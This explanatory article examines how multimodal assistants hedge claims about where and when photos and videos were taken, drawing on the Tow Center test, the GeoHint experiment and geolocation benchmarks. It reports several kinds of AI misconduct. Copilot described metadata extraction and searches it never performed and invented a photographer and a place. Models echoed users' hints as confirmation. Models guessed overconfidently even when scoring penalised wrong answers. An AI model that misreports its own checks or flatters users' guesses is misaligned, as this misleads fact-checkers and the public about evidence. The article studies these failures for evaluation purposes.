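# Calibration of Hedged Claims by Multimodal Assistants about Where and When Images and Video Were Captured

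## What a provenance claim asserts and what a hedge conveys

A multimodal assistant is a chatbot that accepts images, and sometimes video, as well as text. People ask such assistants where and when a picture they found online was taken, often during a war, protest or natural disaster, when old pictures circulate alongside new ones. The reply is a provenance claim, a statement about where, when or by whom an image or video was captured. Assistants often get these claims wrong. Some wrong answers are stated plainly, and others are hedged with "likely" or "appears to be", as are many correct answers. Researchers who study calibration test whether readers can rely on this wording, meaning that claims that sound surer are right more often, and by about as much as the wording suggests.

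The assistant is built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. A typical one consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model, according to *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The encoder divides the picture into small squares, or patches (28 by 28 pixels in the Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide for developers), and turns each into a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list using information from the others, so that the result captures both local detail and overall layout, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains. The projector converts these lists into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model writes the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token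 and picking among the likelier ones. This process produces both the place name and the "probably" in front of it. The design doesn't require the model to estimate how likely the place is to be correct before choosing a hedge.

### The parts of a provenance claim

An assistant might answer, "This appears to be Izmir, probably in autumn 2020." This invented answer makes two claims, one about place and one about date, each with its own hedge. Each claim also implies coarser ones, as Izmir implies Turkey and autumn 2020 implies 2020. A claim's granularity is how specific it is, from country to city to street or from decade to year to day. An answer can be right at one level and wrong at the next. The table shows which parts of the answer would be right in three possible cases.

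| Where and when the photographer worked | "Turkey" | "Izmir" | "2020" | "Autumn 2020" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izmir, November 2014 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Elazığ, eastern Turkey, January 2020 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Samos, Greece, October 2020 | wrong | wrong | right | right |

A grader who marks the sentence only as a whole fails the answer in all three cases and loses the differences between them. The size of the place error also depends on how it is measured. Samos is less than 100 kilometres from Izmir but across a national border, while Elazığ is about 1,000 kilometres away in the same country. Samos is therefore the smaller error by distance on the map, but the larger by the number of steps between two places in a hierarchy of country, region and city. *"Image, Tell me your story!"* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024) used both measures to score automated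 answers about pictures that fact-checkers had already investigated. Its date results varied widely with the level of detail required. The paper's best system, which used models current in 2024 or earlier, gave the exact date for 7.6% of images, the right month for 13.9% and the right year for 19.8%.

A hedge can also be ambiguous when a claim gives a place or date at more than one level of detail. Anyone who is 60% sure of Izmir must be at least 60% sure of Turkey, but "this appears to be Izmir, Turkey" doesn't show whether the doubt is about the city or the country. Similarly, "probably in autumn 2020" could express doubt about the season or the year. "This is western Turkey, possibly Izmir" is more informative because it limits the doubt to the city.

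The invented answer leaves out a third element, the photographer. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, a 2025 test in the Columbia Journalism Review, counted an answer as a success only if location, date and photographer were all correct. That standard suits a fact-checker who has to publish a finding, but a hedge usually applies to one element, so checking it means marking each element separately. Fact-checkers also sometimes use "provenance" more narrowly. In the "5 Pillars" framework that Tonglet and colleagues adopted, it covers only whether the image has appeared before, and source, date, location and motivation are separate questions.

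### Where the evidence comes from

How sure an assistant should be depends on the evidence it has. Visible clues such as landmarks, road signs, vegetation, clothing and the angle of the sun tend to be more useful for working out place than time. A number plate can reveal the country, but a muddy street looks much the same in 2014 and 2020.

Embedded metadata is information that the camera writes into the file. According to Android Authority, a real photo would normally carry the date and time of capture, the camera, its settings and perhaps a GPS position. A newer scheme, Content Credentials, adds a signed record of the file's origin and edits. Where such data is present and genuine, it can establish the time of capture to the minute. It rarely survives publication, because most social media platforms remove it on upload and professional publishing software routinely strips it as well, according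 to the blog post *C2PA Investigations* (2025). Even when it survives, Anthropic states that Claude does not parse or receive metadata from images, and OpenAI says that its models do not process metadata or original file names. An answer from one of these models that cites metadata is therefore not based on any, unless a separate tool in the product read the file and passed the contents on as text. CJR's testers caught one assistant citing metadata it did not have for a screenshot.

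An earlier publication of the same image is usually the strongest evidence. A news agency's copy often comes with a caption, a date and a credit, and even a repost without these details shows the latest date the picture could have been taken. Fact-checkers find such copies with reverse image search, which searches the web for pictures that match a given one. Of the fact-checking articles that Tonglet and colleagues collected, 86% mentioned reverse image search and about 2% mentioned geolocation techniques. In their experiment, however, one search engine found usable pages for only 66% of the images known to have appeared before.

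A claim can also come from the user's text. "Is this the Izmir earthquake?" names a place and hints at a date, and the assistant may simply repeat them. A caption can be a useful lead, but it is often the claim in doubt. Tonglet and colleagues describe a photograph that circulated as an Indian plane evacuating people from Kabul in 2021 but showed a US plane in the Philippines in 2013. An assistant that agrees with the user's caption without checking anything else has no grounds for sounding more certain than the user did.

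### Hedges and the confidence behind them

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "likely", "appears to be" or "possibly". Language-model researchers often call it an epistemic marker. The idea comes from linguistics, where George Lakoff argued in the 1970s that hedges make statements more or less fuzzy. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that readers interpret hedges this way, as covering a range of probabilities rather than a single value.

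Stated confidence is the certainty an answer expresses, either in words ("probably Izmir") or as a number the user has asked for ("Izmir, 70%"). Internal confidence is the certainty an evaluator estimates from the model's behaviour, for example from the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, or from how far its answers agree when it is asked the same question many times. Suppose 20 answers about one photograph include 12 that name Izmir, 2 that say only "western Turkey" and 6 that name Athens. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, count only contradictions against a claim. "Western Turkey" does not contradict Izmir, so the internal confidence in Izmir is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Under a stricter rule that required equivalent answers, it would be 60%, and the model would look less certain merely because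 two of its answers were less specific.

### Calibration, discrimination and faithful hedging

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A perfectly calibrated assistant is right on 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high confidence is on average. We can illustrate the difference with three imaginary assistants that each name a city for the same 100 photographs and each get 60 right.

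Suppose three assistants each answer a question about the same 100 photographs, and each gets 60 right. The first puts "likely" in front of every answer. If its readers take "likely" to mean a 60% chance, it is perfectly calibrated, but the word doesn't help them find the 40 wrong answers. The second says "almost certainly" 50 times and is right in 48 of those cases, and says "possibly" the other 50 times and is right in 12, so its readers know which answers to check. The third sorts the photographs into the same two groups but gives its confidence as 99% for the first group and 90% for the second. It discriminates between right and wrong answers as well as the second assistant does, but it is very poorly calibrated because its answers at 90% are right only 24% of the time.

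In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) illustrate the point about the first assistant with a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and had about as much discrimination as studies of real models report. Because its discrimination was weak, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5% by abstention (declining to make a claim because the evidence is too weak).

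A hedge is faithful when it matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not that confidence is accurate. If 14 of the model's 20 answers are compatible with Izmir, "probably Izmir" is faithful, but "This is Izmir" is unfaithful because it needs a hedge. If all 20 answers named Izmir, "possibly Izmir" would also be unfaithful, because it would express doubt that the answers don't show.

An assistant can pass this test and still mislead. If a model names Izmir in all 20 answers about a photograph from Samos, an unhedged "This is Izmir" is perfectly faithful but false. If, across a whole collection, the model's answers agree with one another 90% of the time but are right only half the time, faithful hedging will produce many "very likely" claims that are wrong half the time. Yona and colleagues (2026) call confident errors of this kind "honest mistakes", and the remedy they give is more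 knowledge, since better wording cannot help.

The 2024 paper argues for faithfulness because calibration may demand too much. To hedge in line with the facts, a model needs some way of telling its true claims from its false ones. Where it has none, the only calibrated policy is to hedge everything equally, as the first assistant above does. Faithfulness depends instead on the model's internal confidence, which is always available in principle. The later paper compares this with a doctor whom patients trust for separating firm diagnoses from hypotheses, rather than for knowing everything. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that techniques for improving calibration against the facts could make hedging less faithful.

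The doctor comparison is less persuasive for photographs. Someone deciding whether to share a picture wants to know where it was taken, and the consistency of the model's answers matters only to the extent that it helps establish that. Yona, Geva and Matias acknowledge that models that handle images still have a lot of room to improve in factual accuracy. Faithfulness is still useful for diagnosis. If an assistant says "definitely" but names four different countries when asked repeatedly, the fault is in the wording. If the wording matches the repeated answers and both are wrong, the fault is in what the model has learned or in the evidence it received.

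### What each kind of error costs the reader

An unhedged false claim can discredit an authentic picture. If an assistant states that a photograph of this week's bombing dates from another war ten years ago, people who trust it will dismiss real evidence as recycled. Confident wrong answers also back up false captions. Some assistants go beyond provenance to the separate question of whether an image is AI-generated, and call a press photograph synthetic because they failed to find it in print. CJR saw this happen with real news pictures. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got misinformation from several chatbots when it asked them about fake content circulating online.

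The harm from too much hedging is harder to see. A journalist with ten pictures and time to verify three needs to know which of the assistant's answers are least certain. If all ten begin with "this appears to be", the wording doesn't help the journalist choose. Readers may also learn to ignore the phrase, even when the assistant has real doubts.

An evaluator can therefore start by measuring the hedge accuracy of "probably", which is the share of the assistant's claims carrying that hedge that turn out to be correct. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) measured a different quantity, the average internal confidence behind the word. A model can have a high value of one and a low value of the other.

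Hedge accuracy, the share of claims with a given hedge that are correct, transfers poorly from one task to another. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured it for seven language models on seven sets of text questions, then checked how well it predicted accuracy on further questions. The average error was about 8 percentage points when the new questions came from the same set and about 18 when they came from a different one. A figure from trivia questions is therefore a poor guide to photographs, and the accuracy of "probably" has to be measured separately for places and for dates, at each granularity. Claims with "probably" might be correct for 80% of the countries an assistant names and 30% of the cities.

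## How assistants arrive at a wrong place or date

An assistant takes several steps to get from a photograph to a claim about it. The vision encoder processes the picture, and the language model then puts part of the encoder's output into words, such as "flooded street" or "Spanish number plate". If the product includes web search, the model writes queries from those words and reads the pages they return. It then picks a place and a date and writes the reply. A mistake at one step carries into later ones, and the reply seldom shows which step caused it.

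### The Tow Center test

Many of the best-documented failures come from a test that CJR published in 2025. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia's journalism school, ran it, and NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse* (2025) names Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar as the investigators. They gave ten pictures by agency photojournalists, all showing the kinds of news events that often attract misinformation, to seven chatbots: two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They asked each chatbot to confirm that the picture was real and to identify its location, date and source. A fact-checker could have found these details fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search.

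Of the 280 queries, 14 (5%) produced an answer with the right location, date and photographer. GPT-5 had the highest success rate, at only slightly more than a quarter. The chatbots did best on location, then date, then photographer, so the 5% figure understates how often they got the location right.

The test used only ten photographs and products from mid-2025, so the success rate is a poor guide to how well today's assistants perform. The individual cases are more useful because the testers could read the search terms and reasoning that some products displayed. But the testers didn't change one factor at a time, so their explanations of particular errors are inferences.

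### From picture to search query

Reverse image search tools such as Google's and TinEye compute a digital fingerprint from an image's colours, shapes, textures and patterns, then look for matching fingerprints in a database to find pages that carry the same picture. Most of the chatbots that CJR tested instead described the picture in words, searched for the description and refined the search over several rounds. GPT-5 sometimes returned links to pages containing the exact image, which suggests that it had run a reverse image search in those cases.

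Searching by description can work. One of the ten pictures, by Alberto Saiz of the Associated Press, showed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, on 30 October 2024. Perplexity noticed a number plate in the Spanish format, southern European stucco and stonework, and muddy brown water. It searched and identified the Valencia floods and the date, then found Saiz by searching for photographers who had covered the floods. The place, date and photographer were all correct, but this was the only one of the ten photographs that Perplexity's Pro Search mode got right. The method was also fragile, because many photographers cover a disaster of that size over several days, and identifying the event does not establish who took a given picture or when. Google's reverse image search led directly to news pages that had published the photograph with its credit.

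A second case shows how searching by a text description can lose visual detail. Sergey Ponomarev photographed a destroyed house in Azgour, Morocco, after the earthquake of September 2023. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high model, in Deep Research mode, mistook the photograph for one of a kitchen in Kharkiv, Ukraine, damaged by shelling. The description "Photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. When the model searches for that phrase, the details that distinguish the two rooms no longer affect the results. Such an answer can cite a real news page with an accurate caption and still be wrong, because the caption belongs to another photograph. The quality of a cited source therefore doesn't justify more confident wording unless the page shows the same image.

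The same weakness affects an assistant's conclusions when a search finds nothing. Every chatbot in the test called at least one genuine photograph AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. They often said this was because no news outlet had published the picture. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza, saying that a "thorough reverse search" had found no copy and that the press would probably have carried such a striking scene. But a search by description can easily miss a published photograph, and Tonglet and colleagues found that a real reverse image search can too. An unpublished picture may also simply be new. Some chatbots also gave inconsistent verdicts, calling a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of it real, or the reverse.

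Describing a picture is more useful when no other copy exists online, as when a witness has just posted it. CJR cites an investigation by Foeke Postma of the open-source research group Bellingcat, in which three ChatGPT models were better than Google Lens at identifying where pictures were taken. In the Tow Center test, most of the chatbots read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest and worked out exactly where the photographer had stood.

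### From clues to a place

The Valencia picture also produced one of the test's clearest errors. Grok, in its deep-research mode, identified many of the clues that Perplexity had used, including the number plate, but gave more weight to a person's shirt that read "Venice Beach". It narrowed its search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy, then chose floods in Venice, Italy, because the other clues suggested Europe. The plate was evidence for Spain specifically, but Grok seems to have used it only to choose between two wrong locations.

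Experiments support the idea that written names can lead assistants to wrong answers. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes SIGNPOST-Bench, in which researchers inserted misleading place names into images and moved models' predictions by hundreds of kilometres. Because the researchers added the names themselves, they could identify the names as the cause of the change. The paper also describes HoloGeo, which found that models give too much weight to prominent landmarks. Neither result proves what happened inside Grok, but both make the testers' explanation more plausible.

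CJR found that a chatbot that got the location wrong often then got the date and photographer wrong as well, as we would expect if a model identifies an event first and looks up the rest afterwards. Suppose an assistant names the right place for 70% of photographs, and gets the date right for 80% of those and none of the others. It then has the right date for 56% of photographs. If it names the right photographer in half of the cases where the date is right and in no others, it does so for 28% of photographs. Putting "probably" in front of all three elements would suggest similar odds for each, although the photographer is less than half as likely to be correct as the place.

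Misidentifying a person can also lead an assistant to the wrong date. Most of the chatbots correctly placed a May 2025 photograph of Pope Leo XIV in the Vatican but named one of his predecessors, usually Francis and sometimes Benedict XVI, and so gave the wrong date and photographer. The testers suggest that the models had seen far more pictures of earlier popes, which made Francis the statistically likelier answer, but they say they can't be sure. The models may also have been trained before Leo became pope that same month, in which case they could not have learned to recognise him in the role.

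Uneven training data may also contribute to errors about places. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on images from videos in which people work out where a picture was taken. Some videos came from YouTube and mostly covered Europe and America, while others came from the Chinese site Bilibili and mostly covered China. Without web search, the models' average score for naming the location was about 61% on the YouTube images and 18% on the Bilibili images. The researchers attribute the gap to regional bias in the models. The comparison alone can't establish this, because the two groups came from different video makers and the Bilibili images may have been harder. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found that the models often used several clues correctly but missed the decisive one.

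### When the user supplies a hint

People who ask about a picture often say roughly where they think they were. Zhang and Wang began their study after one of them photographed a building while travelling and was given the name of a more famous building a few hundred metres away. Their GeoHint experiment tests how much a model relies on a hint that is true but imprecise.

The researchers used street-level photographs from 109 sites in 30 cities and avoided the most famous landmarks. They put the hint "I took this photo near X" before the question, where X was a real place between 0.5 and 6 kilometres from the site. They changed X while keeping the photograph the same, so differences between the answers could be traced to the hint. They also varied how commonly people use X to describe where they are, which a language model rated without seeing the photographs. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude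 Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

The models repeated the hint as their own answer 24.6% of the time. This rate hardly depended on how useful the hint was, at 24.4% for places that people commonly use to say where they are and 22.9% for places that almost nobody uses. It was also similar for near and distant hints, as the table shows. The last two columns give the model's error divided by the hint's distance from the site, so a value of 1 means the answer was as far from the site as the hint was. "Legible" sites are those where the models came within a kilometre at least half the time without a hint.

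| Distance from site to hint | Answers that repeat the hint | Median error ÷ hint distance, illegible sites | Median error ÷ hint distance, legible sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.5 km | 27.4% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1.5–3 km | 22.1% | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 3–6 km | 24.6% | 0.90 | 0.24 |

At legible sites, the models' answers depended less on the hint as it moved farther away. At illegible sites, the median ratio was 1.00 in the two nearer bands, and Zhang and Wang conclude that there "the answer is the hint", which is a stronger claim than their figures support. Models named the hint in 29.6% of answers at illegible sites. Each of these answers has a ratio of about 1, so they can keep the median at 1.00 even though most of the other answers name somewhere nearer or farther away. The hint still strongly influenced the answers. Across all sites, moving it from 0.5 to 6 kilometres away multiplied the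 typical error by 2.8.

A rough hint sometimes helped. At illegible sites, a hint from the nearest band raised accuracy by about 17 to 20 percentage points for the three weakest models. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, which counted any answer within a kilometre as correct, so a model could succeed by repeating a close enough hint. At legible sites, Gemini 3.6 Flash was about 8 points less accurate with a nearby hint than without one.

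The experiment shows that hints change answers, but not why models repeat them. Zhang and Wang suggest that a model that can't identify the scene still has to name something, and the hint is the only name it has. Their instructions made this more likely by forbidding "unknown". When they allowed it, 43.6% of responses gave no building name, compared with 1.6% under the ban. Repetition may therefore be less common in ordinary conversations, where an assistant can say it doesn't know. Another possible cause is training on human ratings, since raters prefer answers that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). A user who reads "this appears to be near Bastille" may take it as confirmation of their own guess when the assistant has only repeated it.

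### Longer searches and longer reasoning

Web search did not consistently reduce these errors when Qian and colleagues ran the same models on the same images with and without it. On a task where the models chose the right country from four options for 500 panoramas, search lowered accuracy slightly on average, and GPT-4o had the largest drop, 13.2%. Search helped a little on 310 more detailed images, where the models had to name a precise location. Among the images with written answers, the average score rose from 72.2 to 76.9 for YouTube and from 21.4 to 22.8 for Bilibili.

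Extra reasoning on the detailed images followed a similar pattern. Three OpenAI models improved when the researchers raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, but raising it from medium to high brought no further gain (an average of 51.5 against 50.7). The researchers attribute this to pictures with few clues, which give a model little to search for or reason about. They illustrate this and other problems with individual cases. GPT-4o used the trees and fencing in one picture to find the right answer without search, but overlooked them when search was on. GLM-4.5V identified the correct territory, then rejected it for a reason that contradicted its own analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro made sensible assumptions about a third picture, but its search ended too early to find the location.

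CJR reports that switching on "Deep Research" or "Extended Thinking" in the Tow Center test produced more answers but not necessarily more correct ones. With Deep Research off, the chatbots were more likely to decline or express uncertainty. Users who turn these modes on may therefore see fewer signs of doubt without getting a more accurate answer, and the longer report can make the answer look better supported than it is.

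### What an answer says about its own evidence

Assistants sometimes describe how they checked a claim, and that description can be false too. For a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot said its checks included extracting the camera's metadata, running reverse image searches on three engines, analysing shadows with a Bellingcat tool and consulting US copyright records. It concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025. The testers had uploaded a screenshot, which contained no camera metadata.

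A model can write "reverse image search confirms this" whether or not it ran a search. Fact-checkers' reports often list several methods, so a model trained on such reports might reproduce the list along with the style. This explanation is an inference, and CJR's reporting doesn't establish how often chatbots misreport their methods. An evaluator needs a record of the tools the product used before counting a claimed check as evidence.

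Copilot's answer was confident and wrong. The testers also saw chatbots correctly say that a photograph was real but hedge with "likely", "appears to be" or "clues point toward". These hedges may be appropriate, since most answers with a well-calibrated "likely" are correct. Individual examples can't show whether a phrase is badly calibrated, because that depends on how often answers that use it are correct.

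### What video adds

A system may discard evidence from a video before the model analyses it. A one-minute clip at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 images, and processing them all takes a lot of computation, so the system may pass only a sample to the model. If it takes one frame every two seconds, the model receives 30, and a road sign visible for one second has a 50% chance of appearing in any of them. If the sample misses the sign, the model could reason well from the frames it has and still name the wrong town.

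A system that passes on only the frames also loses the sound. A regional accent, a station announcement or a remark by the person filming could reveal a place or date that the pictures don't. Qian and colleagues, for example, extracted a single still from each video and separately recorded any spoken or written hints, such as the time of day or that someone took the picture on the way to school. A model that received only the still would not have those hints.

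When a user pastes a link instead of uploading the file, the assistant may receive the video, a transcript, or only the page's title and description, depending on the product. In the last case, its answer about where the clip was filmed would rest on the uploader's caption, which may be the claim the user wants to check. Indicator's *How good are generalist AI tools at identifying public figures in videos* reports that Full Fact found several cases in which Google's AI tools repeated false claims about miscaptioned footage that Full Fact had already debunked. This is consistent with the tools relying on text about the footage, but it doesn't prove that they never processed the footage itself. The Tow Center, GeoHint and *Where on Earth?* tests used still images, so they don't measure how often any of these losses causes a wrong answer about video.

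### Why a model guesses instead of abstaining

Despite these failures, an assistant could still avoid a wrong answer by saying that the evidence is too weak or by naming only the country. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation of why models guess instead, based on the two main stages of training.

During pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Even if that collection contained no errors, some facts would follow no learnable pattern, and a model that predicts plausible text will make some of them up. For facts such as birthdays, the paper proves under simplified assumptions that the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The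 date of an ordinary street photograph seems more like an obscure birthday than a national capital, which appears many times, but this is an inference because the paper's examples are about text.

Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than "I don't know", however weak the evidence, and a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average.

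A penalty for wrong answers changes the result. If *p* is the chance of being right and *L* is the number of points deducted for an error, a guess earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

With a penalty of *L* = 3, the 20% guess has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so abstaining is much better. Guessing is better only when *p*, the probability of being right, is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*), which is 75% here.

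Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They also note that web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn a point when the search doesn't find an answer. The same incentive favours specific answers, because a model that writes "September 30" might earn a point where "sometime in autumn" would earn none.

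Tests of geolocation can reward guessing even when they give partial credit. Qian and colleagues score written locations by counting how many levels in a row are correct, starting with the country. An answer with the right city and an invented street earns the same score as one that stops at the city. Guessing a street therefore can't lower the score and might raise it, although a wrong street would mislead a user who went there.

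The arithmetic shows how a model can maximise its score, but it is harder to establish whether this is why assistants guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They put 4,326 factual text questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first added a simple safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would therefore reject the safeguard.

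The researchers then told the models how they would score each answer. The models abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question, because they still guessed when their chance of being right was too low. This is direct evidence that the finished models were overconfident, but showing that grading caused it would require training the same model under different scoring schemes.

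Human ratings may add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and training can pass this preference on to the model. This would help explain why assistants give wrong answers without hedging, but it explains less well why some attach "likely" to nearly everything.

The grading argument also explains guessing better than it explains hedging. A grader who looks only for the correct city may give "Izmir" and "probably Izmir" the same mark. This rewards naming a city, but it doesn't reward saving "probably" for answers that are less likely to be right.

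## Building a test set with known places and dates

To find out how often an assistant's "probably" is right, an evaluator needs photographs whose place and date are known. Several research groups have published such collections, but they were comparing models' accuracy, and some of their choices don't suit a test of hedging. An evaluator who reuses or extends a collection has to decide which images to include, how to establish where and when each was taken, what counts as a correct answer, and which images should get no confident answer.

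### Choosing the images

Everyday scenes test what a model can infer when there is no published copy to find. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,455 ground-level photographs from 80 countries and avoids landmarks and scenes full of text. For each photograph, a model must give the season, month, time of day and daylight phase (such as morning or sunset), and the continent, country, climate zone, type of environment and coordinates. The model doesn't have to give the year, which is usually what matters when an old picture resurfaces.

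*GTPred* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026) uses 370 historical photographs spanning more than 120 years. They come from TimeGuessr Explained, a website that publishes worked answers to a daily photo-guessing game. The game needs pictures that players have some chance of solving, so the set may contain few that nobody could place.

News images are closest to what people ask assistants about. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) uses two existing collections: TARA, with 15,429 photographs from New York Times articles up to 2021, and 5Pils-OOC, with 624 images from fact-checking articles. *M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) contains 4,982 images that 22 fact-checking organisations had investigated.

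| Kind of image | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes (TimeSpot) | Inference from shadows, plants and buildings | The year; signs, landmarks and news events |
| Historical photographs (GTPred) | The year, from clothing, architecture and historical events | The month and day |
| News images (TARA and 5Pils-OOC, M4FC) | Real events, with dates as exact as the day | Ordinary pictures that nobody has published |

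The accuracy of an assistant's hedges on one task is a poor predictor of their accuracy on another, so an evaluator of a general-purpose assistant needs to test it on at least news images and unpublished everyday scenes, and report the results for each separately.

### Establishing the true place and date

Wasi and colleagues calculated most of their labels from the time and coordinates recorded with each photograph. The timestamp gives the month, the month and hemisphere give the season, and the height of the sun at that time and place gives the daylight phase. A camera whose clock was set wrong would produce false labels, so five annotators compared the labels with shadows, weather and vegetation and rejected images they couldn't reconcile.

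Even carefully labelled images can be scored incorrectly. In a breakdown by season, all ten models score 0% on autumn, which Wasi and colleagues treat as a failure to recognise the season. Their overall figures contradict this. GPT-5-mini named the right season for 58.43% of all images, but its correct answers for spring, summer and winter cover only about 45% of all images. The rest of its correct answers must be for autumn images. The software that produced the breakdown may have treated "fall" and "autumn" as different answers.

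For news images, the correct place and date come from a published article. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o extract these and other details from each fact-checking article. Pairs of crowdworkers reviewed a sample of these labels but often disagreed, so the researchers themselves checked the whole test set against the articles. They found only 0.7% of the labels wrong or partly wrong, so the crowdworkers had rejected many correct ones.

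An article may also give less detail than the photographer knew. Tonglet and colleagues note that the most detailed level in the TARA and 5Pils-OOC labels is often arbitrary, so they ignore any extra detail in a model's answer. If the label is "2015" and the assistant says "14 March 2015", the evaluator can mark the year but not the day. The test set should therefore record how specific the evidence for each item is.

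### How people and models perform on everyday scenes

Wasi and colleagues tested 27 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several versions of Qwen, Llama, InternVL and GLM. They also gave the images to undergraduates and to geology and geography graduates, whom they call experts. The table shows the best model for each question.

| Question | Best model | Undergraduates | Experts |
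|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 77.59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking) | 45.98% | 67.89% |
| Season | 65.81% (o4-mini) | 68.89% | 86.56% |
| Month | 48.20% (o4-mini) | 28.39% | 46.06% |
| Daylight phase | 64.09% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 77.89% | 92.22% |
| Time of day, within an hour | 33.74% (GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking) | 41.92% | 57.89% |

The best model beat the experts on country, but the experts were far ahead on season, daylight phase and time of day. Wasi and colleagues say that models lag behind experts on every question about time, but o4-mini was slightly better than the experts on the month. Models often gave round times such as 09:00, 12:00 or 18:00, which suggests that they were falling back on stock guesses rather than estimating the time from the light. All these models are older than those in today's leading assistants, so how performance differs between questions is more useful than the individual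 scores.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking also had the smallest distance error, 892.54 kilometres. The paper variously calls this figure a median and a mean, but its formula averages the errors over all the images, so it is a mean. The typical answer could be much closer than that, because a few large errors can raise a mean substantially. If 100 of the 1,455 answers were 9,000 kilometres out, they alone would add about 620 kilometres.

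### Deciding what counts as correct

Suppose a photographer took a picture in Lyon in 2016 and the assistant answers, "France, 2014 to 2018." The answer is correct but less specific than the truth. Marking each level of detail separately gives the following result.

| Level | Truth | Answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | France | correct |
| Region | Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes | none | no claim |
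| City | Lyon | none | no claim |
| Decade | 2010s | 2010s | correct |
| Range of years | includes 2016 | 2014 to 2018 | correct |
| Exact year | 2016 | none | no claim |

If the evaluator counted a missing city as an error instead of marking it "no claim", "probably France" would look overconfident even when it is true. But with this mark, an assistant could avoid errors by never naming anything smaller than a continent, so the evaluator should report how often the assistant makes a claim at each level, as well as how often those claims are correct.

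Scores that combine several levels can favour a specific but false answer. In GTPred, a correct country or state earns 0.2 points each, and a correct city or place 0.3 each. For a single year, the score is

1 − (error in years) / *T*,

with a minimum of zero, where *T* is the largest error that earns any credit. For a range, it is the number of years that the answer and the truth share, divided by the number of years that either covers. "France, 2014 to 2018" therefore earns 0.2 for place and 1/5 = 0.2 for date.

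"Paris, 2014" also scores 0.2 for place, because the country is right. For the date it scores 1 − 2/*T*, which is 0.8 if *T* is 10 years and more than 0.2 whenever *T* is above 2.5 years. An answer with the wrong city and the wrong year can therefore outscore one with no errors. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive to guess in tests of text questions.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models: o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Grok 4.1, three sizes of Qwen3-VL and four of InternVL3.5. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 0.8762 for year and 0.8526 for location. These scores are not percentages of correct answers, and Li and colleagues don't give the value of *T*. If every answer were a single year within the tolerance, the year score would mean an average error of 1.2 years with *T* = 10, but 6.2 years with *T* = 50.

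Other scoring rules do penalise the false city. Tonglet and colleagues used one that compares the chain of places in the answer (Paris, France, Europe) with the chain for the true location (Lyon, France, Europe). "France" scores 0.8 and "Paris, France" scores 0.67. They also used a distance score, which starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 for every 100 kilometres of error. Paris is about 390 kilometres from Lyon, so it scores 0.61. "France" has no single position, so its score depends on which point the software uses to represent the country.

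### Whether dates are harder than places

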